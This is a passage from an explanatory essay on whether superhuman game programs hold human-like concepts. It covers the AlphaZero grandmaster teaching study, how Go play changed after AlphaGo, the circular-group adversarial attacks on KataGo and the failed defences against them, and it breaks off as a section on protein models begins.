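| Raw input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of the main network) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 (start of the policy output) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games occupy 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5 percent. Schut and colleagues also checked two layers leading to the value output, where the difference was two directions in one layer and none in the other. They take the gaps at layers 19 and 23 as a sign that AlphaZero's games may involve concepts absent from human games, and they searched for concepts at those layers.

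The researchers considered the objection that AlphaZero reaches more varied positions than humans do. They ruled this out because AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input than human games. But input rank is a crude measure of variety. It mostly reflects which pieces appear on which squares somewhere in the sample, so two samples can have the same input rank even if their pieces combine in very different ways.

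The 412 extra directions are also not 412 separate concepts, because a single concept could spread over several directions and many directions may have no meaning on their own. The comparison supports the claim that AlphaZero's games activate the network in ways that grandmaster games don't, which isn't surprising because the network learned from its own games. It doesn't show whether grandmasters would find the ideas behind those games unfamiliar, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

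### Teaching the grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part. All four have held a world championship title of some kind. Kramnik had co-written McGrath and colleagues' earlier paper on AlphaZero, so he already knew the program's style well.

Each player received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round, and worked at home. The study had three phases:

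1. For two hours, the player solved puzzles without help, choosing a move and writing down the reasoning behind it.
2. For one hour, the player studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives.
3. For two hours, the player solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues didn't tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept, so the players had to work this out from examples. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but according to the preprint, they marked a matching move wrong if the player's written reasoning was wrong.

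All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

### A bishop move that one grandmaster missed

In one puzzle from the first phase, White has to decide where to develop a bishop. The grandmaster played it to e3 (9.Be3), a natural square close to the center. AlphaZero played it two squares further, to g5 (9.Bg5). Black can attack it there by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 after all.

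The bishop is on e3 and it is Black's turn, just as if White had played it there at once, except that Black's pawn now stands on h6. This benefits White because that pawn will help to shelter Black's king after castling, and moving it leaves a weakness.

The weakness matters in a line where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White loses nine points of material and gets six back. The sacrifice still gives White the better position when the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but it loses when the pawn is still on h7.

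Human players already know how to provoke a pawn move that weakens a king's defenses, and that a queen sacrifice can work. Schut and colleagues consider combining the two ideas novel, particularly because White gets no immediate reward for the queen and just keeps developing pieces. The grandmaster found the bishop move clever and noted that the pawn on h6 would also give White's advancing pawns a target. The queen sacrifice never happens in AlphaZero's main line, so it is only part of the case for the move.

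*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a commentary on the chess site Lichess, questions whether the players lacked a concept. Strong players often notice an idea but reject it because they miss a crucial move several steps later, and weighing two ideas can be harder than finding them. On this view, a grandmaster may have overlooked 9.Bg5 because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. Moving a single pawn by one square turns a losing sacrifice into a good one. This supports the explanation, because no general principle would tell a player that without calculating the line.

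A second puzzle from the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, to prepare to advance the pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this one too. After the lesson, their score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four.

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the bishop move and the queen move have in common. They describe the concept as improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's while exploiting tactical weaknesses, but that would fit a large part of good chess. They also looked for links to known concepts and found connections with *space* (control of territory) and *recapture*. However, their full graph connects 29 percent of possible pairs, so a single connection doesn't narrow the meaning much.

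### A concept that one grandmaster did not learn

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* also describes a failure. The concept involved playing for space and a better position despite having less material. In the first phase, White was a pawn down, and the grandmaster correctly advanced the g-pawn, as AlphaZero did, but missed a subtle queen move behind the pawns and the slow advance it supported.

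In the last phase, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the far left of the board (18.a4), leaving its king in the center and not trying to win back material. The grandmaster rejected the move because Black could reply by moving a rook to try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn to weaken Black's pawns.

So the player answered correctly before the lesson and incorrectly after it. The preprint suggests that people give more priority to king safety and less to space and active pieces, and that this concept may need more examples. If so, the disagreement was over whether space and activity were worth the material, which would make this an example of different weighting. But the grandmaster had grasped only the general plan in the earlier puzzle, so missing the details may also have contributed to the error.

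### How much the scores prove

In total, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). If every answer were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly 2 or 3 percent of the time. The first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 additional correct answers. Without that player, the scores go from 13 out of 40 to 19 out of 39, a gap that chance would produce about one time in seven.

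Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The average comes from a net gain of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, with scores rising on eight concepts, staying the same on three and falling on two. These results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gains vary least if five of the increases were two puzzles, the other three were one puzzle, and both decreases were one puzzle. Their standard deviation is then 1.14, which is divided by √13 to get the standard error.

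There is no explanation in the main text of how 0.12 was calculated. It could be the square of the standard error, in which case the standard error would be about 0.35. With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still statistically significant by the usual standard, but by a much smaller margin than the published figure implies. Counting the concepts whose scores rose or fell gives weaker evidence. If each of the ten concepts whose scores changed had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11 percent of the time.

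The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players might have improved because they had warmed up on a dozen similar puzzles. Or they might have learned that these puzzles have strange answers and that they should look past the natural move, which would help with every concept. A player who scored zero out of 12 and then saw all 12 solutions would almost certainly have learned this.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, but reply that elite players are harder to prime than weaker players because they routinely look for unusual moves. That's plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The human study needed a comparison like the one in their experiment with AI students, where some students learned from random AlphaZero positions. For example, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking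 the same final test.

Such controls are practical in chess. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment that taught two basic tactics, forks and pins. Some learners received useful explanations of the recommended moves, some received none, and others received placebo explanations, which look like explanations but have no useful content. Recruiting enough world champions for three groups would be much harder, and Schut and colleagues present their study only as a proof of concept. They gave each player different concepts so that they could test more of them, which means no two players can be compared on the same set.

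The scores are also an imperfect measure of what the players knew or learned. Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, but the preprint explains that the best move did not have to be clearly better than the rest, so a puzzle could have several good moves. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero made a pawn move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves also kept the draw while giving a human opponent chances to go wrong. A player could therefore lose a point without lacking any concept. In the last phase, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so some of them may have learned more than the scores show.

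Even a perfect study of these 13 concepts would reveal little about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn. Each concept was sparse and linear and had already passed a test of whether an AI could learn it from examples. Those requirements probably favor concepts that people can learn too. The students were also among the best players alive. As Lomasov and colleagues point out, all the positions came from standard chess, so the study can't show whether the concepts hold in unusual positions.

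*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the AlphaZero study pioneering, but notes that few studies have tried to use the knowledge in superhuman chess programs to teach people.

### New concepts or different weighting

Schut and colleagues looked for knowledge that machines have and people lack, but they explain their results mostly with concepts that people and machines share. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position and in how it combines them. It gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

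One example shows the last difference. White's queen and rooks are lined up near Black's king, and most strong players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn. AlphaZero withdraws the queen to White's back row and starts moving its pieces to the opposite side, because the attack can't break through. Any club player can understand that explanation, but people probably find the move hard to consider because they have already committed to attacking.

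Some of the differences may not involve chess concepts. AlphaZero trained against itself, so it learned to expect strong replies, whereas people look for moves that a tired or nervous opponent will answer badly. Its training gave it no reason to win quickly. It can also take on complicated positions that a person would avoid for fear of miscalculating.

Schut and colleagues respond to the objection that the extracted concepts aren't really new by arguing that any description in words will make a concept sound familiar, because words stand for ideas people already have. A truly new concept, they say, might need a new term. This is fair, but it also means that the descriptions can't be evidence of novelty. A better test would be whether known chess concepts, reweighted, can predict AlphaZero's choices on a concept's prototypes. If they can, a different weighting would be enough to explain the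 results. The case for a new concept would be much stronger if they failed and the extracted vector succeeded.

For now, a different weighting of familiar concepts explains the published examples at least as well as a new concept does. The study also provides some evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system by studying its choices, even when nobody can put the lesson into words.

### Move 37 and Go after AlphaGo

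The most famous candidate for an idea that only a machine would have is a move in Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Schut and colleagues use the move as their main example of superhuman knowledge.

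A low probability shows that people would not have expected the move, but not why AlphaGo chose it. The program might have had a concept that Go players lacked, applied familiar ideas differently, or just calculated further ahead. One move isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so what Go players did over the following years is more informative.

Many Go players felt they had to start again. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes the top-ranked player Ke Jie, who said after losing to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go.

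In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how professional Go play changed, using more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each move with the one it would have chosen. For example, if KataGo gave its own move a 52 percent chance of winning and the professional's move 49 percent, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100.

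The quality of play barely improved from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game, and found that this move tended to come earlier after AlphaGo.

Before 2016, these novel moves scored an average of 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which almost closed the gap.

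Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the professionals understood Go better or had just memorized the computer's moves. About 60 percent of the human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 percent of games had become unique by move 21. Players also responded better right after an opponent had departed from the computer's recommendations. The rise in novelty remained when the researchers added 600,000 computer moves to the historical record so that copied moves would no longer count as new.

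These tests make pure memorization unlikely, but players may still have memorized a good deal. A player who remembers the computer's second choice would still play a different move from its first choice. Go players also learn standard sequences for a corner of the board, and can reuse them in games that are unique as a whole. KataGo is also used to score the quality of play, so playing more like a computer automatically raises the score, although KataGo is strong enough for its scores to be a reasonable measure.

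A comparison of players from before and after 2016 can't by itself prove that AI caused the improvement, but other research provides some of the missing evidence. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017, after which younger players improved considerably more than older ones. AlphaGo had beaten Lee a year earlier, so the timing suggests that being able to study with a program mattered more than seeing one win.

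The professionals learned without anyone extracting a concept from a network. They could look at a program's moves and its estimates of who was winning, similar to what the chess grandmasters received. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models can now also explain their actions in English. That could speed up learning, though an explanation can help a student without describing the computation that produced the move.

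A longer history makes the change look smaller. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyzed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, concentrating on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. This doesn't mean that players went back to their old openings, but the main families of openings stayed the same, and a map of the first 50 moves showed no new clusters. By comparison, young professionals transformed opening play in the early 1930s.

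The two results are compatible, because players can make better and more original choices within a family of openings without abandoning it. Ke Jie does seem to have exaggerated, though, since programs that taught themselves Go from the rules alone ended up with much of the opening play that people had developed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, over 300 years of human games, players' moves increasingly matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, with a steep rise after 2017. The earlier part of that trend can't be the result of copying, because no such programs existed yet.

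The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict such agreement, at least for openings. The degree of agreement also depends on which people the program is compared with. Beheim thinks that AlphaGo's play was not necessarily revolutionary to players in 2016 but would have been in 1916, and that players in feudal Japan would have found it completely alien.

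## The circular-group weakness of superhuman Go programs

Professional Go players have improved since 2016 by studying programs that play far better than they do. Yet these programs misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring, a mistake that someone who has played for a few months could avoid. An opponent who knows how to build the ring can beat them. The programs' concept of a safe group seems to have a different boundary from the human one, because their judgments match people's for almost every group in normal games and differ for a rare kind.

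### Groups, liberties and eyes

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same color that touch along the lines form a *group*. The empty intersections directly next to a group are its *liberties*. A single stone in open space has four liberties, and a pair of touching stones has six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures every stone in it. Otherwise stones stay where they are, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

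An *eye* is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. The opponent can never capture a group with two separate eyes, because filling one still leaves the other as a liberty. Players call such a group alive and call a group dead if it can't avoid capture. When two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, so they count liberties to see who will win.

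A *circular group* is a connected chain of stones that closes on itself around other stones. David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks large circular groups that aren't already safe occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000.

### An attacker that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win, and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's parameters, but it could submit any position to KataGo's network, and its tree search used the outputs to predict KataGo's replies.

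The first attacker found a trick that worked only when KataGo used little or no search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained again. The second attacker learned to capture circular groups. Using 600 visits per move, it had these results against KataGo without the passing rule:

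| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Network only, no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour to choose a single move on a good home computer.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats every professional, but nearly any amateur can beat the attacker. One of the researchers, a Go novice, did so, and the attacker earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu in more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS. It is this weak even though its training used about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

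In a typical game, the attacker opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. On move 20 the attacker began to build a small square group that any player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones eventually joined into a ring. Starting at move 74, the attacker took more than 100 moves to surround the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

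For most of such a game, KataGo's value output corresponds to a win probability above 99 percent. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture, when it's far too late to save the group.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and a professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The same approach worked against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, when it used 100,000 visits per move.

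More search helps KataGo but doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight with 500,000. After further training, the attacker set its traps more moves ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with 1 million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits. The search relies on the network to evaluate positions, so if the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the lines in which the ring dies.

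### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu's explanation starts from the design of KataGo's network, which was *convolutional*. In such a network, each point on the board mainly exchanges information with its immediate neighbors, so information takes many layers to cross the board. KataGo also has some components that share information across the whole board, but the details of a large group still have to pass from neighbor to neighbor.

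A network like this could count a group's liberties by having each stone send a running total to the next. Let *e*(*s*) be the number of empty points next to stone *s*. The report that *s* sends to its neighbor *t* is

*m*(*s*→*t*) = *e*(*s*) + Σ *m*(*u*→*s*)

where the sum covers every neighbor *u* of *s* in the group except *t*. To get the group's total, a stone adds its own liberties to all the reports it receives.

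Three black stones in a row in open space have 3, 2 and 3 liberties. The left stone passes 3 to the middle one, which adds its own 2 and passes 5 to the right one. The right stone adds 3 and gets 8, the correct total. The other two stones also get 8, and further rounds of passing don't change the totals. The method also works on branching chains, as long as no two stones share a liberty, because every branch has an end where the counting starts.

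A ring of 16 black stones along the border of a five-by-five square, with white stones inside and outside, might have only three liberties left, each next to a different stone. Each clockwise report starts as one stone's own count. After 16 rounds, it has included every stone once and equals 3, the correct total. But the report keeps going around the ring and adds the same liberties again, reaching 6 after 32 rounds and 9 after 48. Counterclockwise reports grow in the same way, so a group close to capture comes to look very safe.

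The number of layers limits how far this count can go. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, notes that information in Leela Zero's convolutional network can travel at most two points per layer, or 80 points over its 40 layers. That is enough for five laps of this ring and a clockwise count of 15. A real network wouldn't follow the example exactly, since each layer learns its own computation. Wu expects very small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, to cause no trouble, because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

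A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted. That takes more of the network's capacity, and self-play offers almost no reward for it when the simple method works in over 99.9 percent of games.

Wu tested the idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When an edit stopped the surrounding chain from linking back to itself but left the stones inside trapped, KataGo judged the position correctly. When the ring stayed intact, KataGo was still wrong, whether most of the liberties were inside the ring or outside. This is good evidence that the ring causes the mistake, but it doesn't show that the network is counting liberties twice. Wu thought the explanation was over 70 percent likely to be broadly right.

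### What the network might be miscounting

According to Wang and colleagues, a hand-written algorithm counts liberties and gives the result to KataGo's network as part of its input. So the network misjudges circular groups even though it receives the correct count.

Wu's later comments on Du's work suggest a way around this difficulty. Expert players care less about literal liberties than about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. For example, a group with two liberties can take three moves to capture if the opponent must first make a preparatory move. Wu expects networks to track something closer to this fuzzier quantity, using many rules of thumb that almost always work.

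Wu also suspects that networks count eyes twice around a ring, and recommends studying eyes first. A group with many liberties can still die, but a group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it. If the network counts a partial eye repeatedly around the ring until the total reaches two, it should rate the group as completely safe. I think this explains KataGo's 99 percent confidence better than a miscount of liberties does. No direct evidence from inside the network supports either explanation.

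Du's main result makes it more plausible that Go networks rely on such shortcuts. Du studied *ladders*, in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture some stones and the other keeps extending them diagonally across the board. The threatened stones usually escape if they reach a friendly stone, called a ladder breaker. People read a ladder by imagining the moves one after another.

Every beginner learns to judge ladders, but Leela Zero's network seems to do it differently from a person. Du copied activations from positions with a breaker into matching positions without one. Changing a single *channel* (one activation for each point on the board) in the first five layers produced about 80 percent of the breaker's effect on the network's choice of move. Yet this channel stayed nearly the same when Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder. The network apparently detects a stone on a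 certain diagonal and computes later whether it matters. It also uses separate features for ladders in different directions, while a person needs only one rule.

Unlike KataGo, Leela Zero receives no liberty counts, only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is. Wu found that it and two other programs trained in AlphaZero's style misjudge circular groups as badly as KataGo does. Leela Zero would therefore be better than KataGo for testing whether a network counts liberties around the ring more than once.

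### Traces in the activations

Wang and colleagues studied KataGo's internals by comparing pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. In each pair, one position had a complete ring and the other had a broken or unfinished one. They chose the pairs so that the change had almost no effect on the score, the liberties, the best moves or which groups were alive. In the pairs where the ring was dead, many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

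At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board between the two positions. The difference was fainter when the circular group was safe anyway, and it disappeared when the ring was broken in both positions. The same channels stood out when Wang and colleagues compared the original network with one trained on circular positions. The ring therefore affects specific channels, and training against the attack changes those same channels.

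This trace may be a consequence of the mistake rather than its cause. In other measurements, the two networks began to differ substantially around layer 21, and Wang and colleagues caution that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root of the problem. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching on Leela Chess Zero, and the same method could be applied here. If copying these channels' activations from a position with a broken ring into one with a complete ring corrected KataGo's judgment, that would show that the mistake passes through them.

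### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08 percent of its self-play games from hand-picked positions in which the attack was already under way. Five months later, the original attacker won none of 400 games against an updated network that used search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated networks. It won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured a circular group, but at the side of the board instead of in the corner. Its score against the older KataGo fell from 97.3 to 55.8 percent, which suggests that the older and updated networks misjudge somewhat different positions.

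Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. They trained a new attacker against each defended program, and every defense failed:

| Defense | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
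| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defense was KataGo's own training on circular positions. By December 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training as the network in the 47 percent result. Its developers added positions from the successful new attacks in February 2024, but the next attacker beat the May 2024 network by building a larger, more elongated ring.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve a ring. In this *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, and this rule blocks the recapture, which brings a dead group of the attacker's back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input marks moves that the rule forbids. The attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

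For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a version of KataGo and training an attacker against it. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Each new version soon won more than 95 percent of games against the attacker it had trained against, but the next attacker usually found another circular group that worked. The variations looked much alike to people and were about equally easy for them to defend against.

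They also trained a fresh attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions. Its training took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the final version. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, again with a circular group, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. The training made KataGo harder to attack but didn't teach it a general rule for circular groups.

### What the transformer result does to Wu's explanation

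The third defense tested whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues used a *vision transformer*, which can pass information between distant parts of the board in a single step, and trained the program only on games it played against itself. At 32,768 visits, it was about as strong as the best professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, and it won two of three games against professionals.

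The original attacker had never played a transformer, but it beat this one in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand with a circular group, and its network evaluated such groups incorrectly even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks don't cause the weakness, and consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that neither side's moves challenge.

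Part of Wu's explanation was that a convolutional network has to pass information from neighbor to neighbor. That constraint can't be necessary for the weakness if a transformer has the weakness too. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might or might not have it. A transformer can look across the board, but it may still learn to count from stone to stone, because that ability doesn't force it to use a correct method. The other part of Wu's explanation, that self-play contains too few circular groups to correct a simple method, still applies equally to both designs.

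Rarity can't be the full explanation either. The repeated adversarial training included a great many circular groups, and KataGo still failed on new variations. A ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and the stones inside can be alive or dead, so the number of possible fights around it is enormous. The network seems to learn these cases a few at a time, whereas a person who understands why the ring is in danger can apply the same reasoning to all of them.

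### Evidence from 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and the evidence about Go programs in 2026 is less direct. Ke Jie, who once called AlphaGo flawless, said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by playing like an idiot. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, Ke said researchers first used a very weak AI to beat a strong one, and people then found they could do the same with chaotic-looking moves. He said the method works even after giving the program nine stones.

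This closely matches the circular-group attack, including Pelrine's win with a nine-stone handicap. But Ke didn't identify a KataGo version or give a win rate, so his remarks can't show how much the training since 2024 has helped. He also claimed that the trick would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017, which is plausible because the programs built to reproduce AlphaGo's methods have the weakness.

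A match in July 2026 tested KataGo more conventionally. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game but won the next two (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. He won the second game by opening with a large, well-known corner sequence that left less room on the board for KataGo to catch up, then defending his lead (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns.

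Shin's wins are little evidence about KataGo's concepts, because he could win by protecting his head start even if the program misunderstood nothing. They do suggest that KataGo's lead over the best human is limited under these conditions. That makes it more striking that people can give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still beat it by exploiting its weakness with circular groups.

### A missing concept or a different boundary

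Tseng and colleagues write that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". If so, KataGo lacks a concept that people have. KataGo may instead have a concept of a safe group that nearly always matches the human one but is wrong for circular groups.

The evidence mostly favors a different boundary. KataGo could hardly play at a superhuman level without judging almost every ordinary group well. Its judgment became correct when Wu broke the ring, so the error is confined to a narrow kind of position. The channels at layer 26 also react to rings, though this may be only because the network is miscounting, without representing the ring as a shape.

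Tseng and colleagues' view has some merit, though. A player who understands capture can count the liberties of any group, including one with a shape they have never seen. If KataGo can't do this even after extensive training on circular groups, it's fair to doubt whether it has the same concept as a person. I think KataGo reaches its judgments by a different method, which gives its concept a different boundary. People's concept of a liberty comes from a rule that covers every case, while KataGo's network has to learn from examples how liberties affect a group's safety.

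The mistake would also be very hard to find with linear probes. Suppose researchers trained a probe for "this group is safe" on one position from each of 100,000 ordinary games. By Wu's estimate, fewer than 100 of the games would contain a large circular group in any danger. Even if the probe got all of these wrong, its accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. Players and developers had studied KataGo's games for years without discovering that they could reliably exploit the weakness. Researchers discovered this by training a program to beat KataGo.

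### The argument over natural abstractions

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts the weakness against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Go has few concepts, and among the most basic are liberties and the distinction between live and dead groups. The post's writer had been certain that strong programs would learn these concepts robustly. Instead, KataGo learned something similar that worked in training but failed under adversarial attack.

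A commenter argued more precisely that if natural concepts attract every learner, no stable concept should be extremely close to "liberty" yet different from it. KataGo appears to have such a concept, and weak players can exploit the difference to win. This kind of mismatch is stronger evidence against Wentworth's version of the hypothesis than a new concept would be.

Wu replied that a network could learn either of two simple concepts. One is the set of all empty points next to a group, with each point counted once. The other is a running total passed from stone to stone, with a correction for empty points that touch the group on several sides. The first is more elegant, but the second is easier to compute because it doesn't require remembering which stones have already been counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that follows links between items without recording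 which ones it has visited. The two concepts rarely give different results in ordinary games, so a slight advantage in ease of learning can decide which one a network learns.

I find this explanation of how the divergence could arise convincing, but it doesn't resolve the problem for the strong form of the hypothesis. If Wu is right, which concept is natural depends partly on what a learner can easily compute, which differs between networks and people. The divergence doesn't contradict Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, because its approximate version allows rare disagreements.

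Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the attack, arguing that the attacker and human players found the same structure in Go and that even the flaw in KataGo's concept has a simple description in human terms. The attacker started from random settings and never saw a human game, yet people can describe its strategy in terms of live groups, encirclement and capturing races. The attacker could easily have won instead with a series of slightly odd moves in which nobody could find a pattern.

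This reply is strongest for the original attack, which Pelrine learned from game records. Later attacks were harder to copy. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the new circular attacks. Pelrine reproduced the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit per move, and failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. The researchers could describe the shapes on the board, but they suspect that the attack also depends on how KataGo values moves elsewhere, which people find hard to judge. So part of what the attacking programs learned about KataGo may be difficult for people to learn.

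A third reply was that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and making it more robust would bring it closer. The post's writer had left open whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training would remove, or so many errors that a new attacker could always find another. The later attacks fit the second possibility better, but nearly all of them used circular groups, so they don't show that KataGo's other basic concepts are equally fragile.

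### Human blind spots

Human experts have blind spots too. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves overlooked quiet moves that were better than their own, and any superhuman program finds mistakes in a professional's games. KataGo's failure on circular groups would be less surprising if human experts had comparable weaknesses that nobody had searched for as hard.

In the forum thread, the post's writer expects that a program trained to beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would find flaws that only another top player could exploit. KataGo's flaw is different because recognizing the danger takes so little skill. A commenter replied that if someone found a winning trick by querying a simulated Carlsen millions of times, it would be debatable whether they had really beaten him. Wang and colleagues' attacker had that kind of access to KataGo, but nobody has it to a person. A frozen copy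 of Carlsen might also have embarrassing weaknesses.

People and KataGo also differ in how they overcome this weakness. A person who lost to a circular group would ask what went wrong and watch for circular groups in the next game, while a network whose weights are fixed can keep losing the same way. Tseng and colleagues note that it's easy to tell novices how to defend against the attack. KataGo can't take advice in words, so its developers had to train it on example positions, which protected it mainly against the attacks those positions came from.

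Human players judge large circular groups in danger correctly because they can count the liberties, even though they have seen very few of these groups. They are so rare in professional play that, according to Wu, one usually makes the news in the Go world. The versions of KataGo that trained against the attack trained on far more of them, so lack of experience doesn't explain this difference.

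## Protein models: known biology, unnamed features and failed physics tests

When a model's representation of a protein differs from a biologist's understanding of it, the biologist may be wrong, because people didn't write the rules of biology. Go is different because people wrote its rules, so anyone can check a program's evaluation of a group by counting.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Two kinds of AI model work with these chains. A *structure predictor* takes a protein's sequence, meaning the order of its amino acids, and predicts the position of each atom. The best known is DeepMind's AlphaFold, whose 2021 version came close to laboratory accuracy on many proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs.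 A *protein language model* learns from sequences alone. It is trained to predict hidden amino acids in natural proteins from the rest of the chain.

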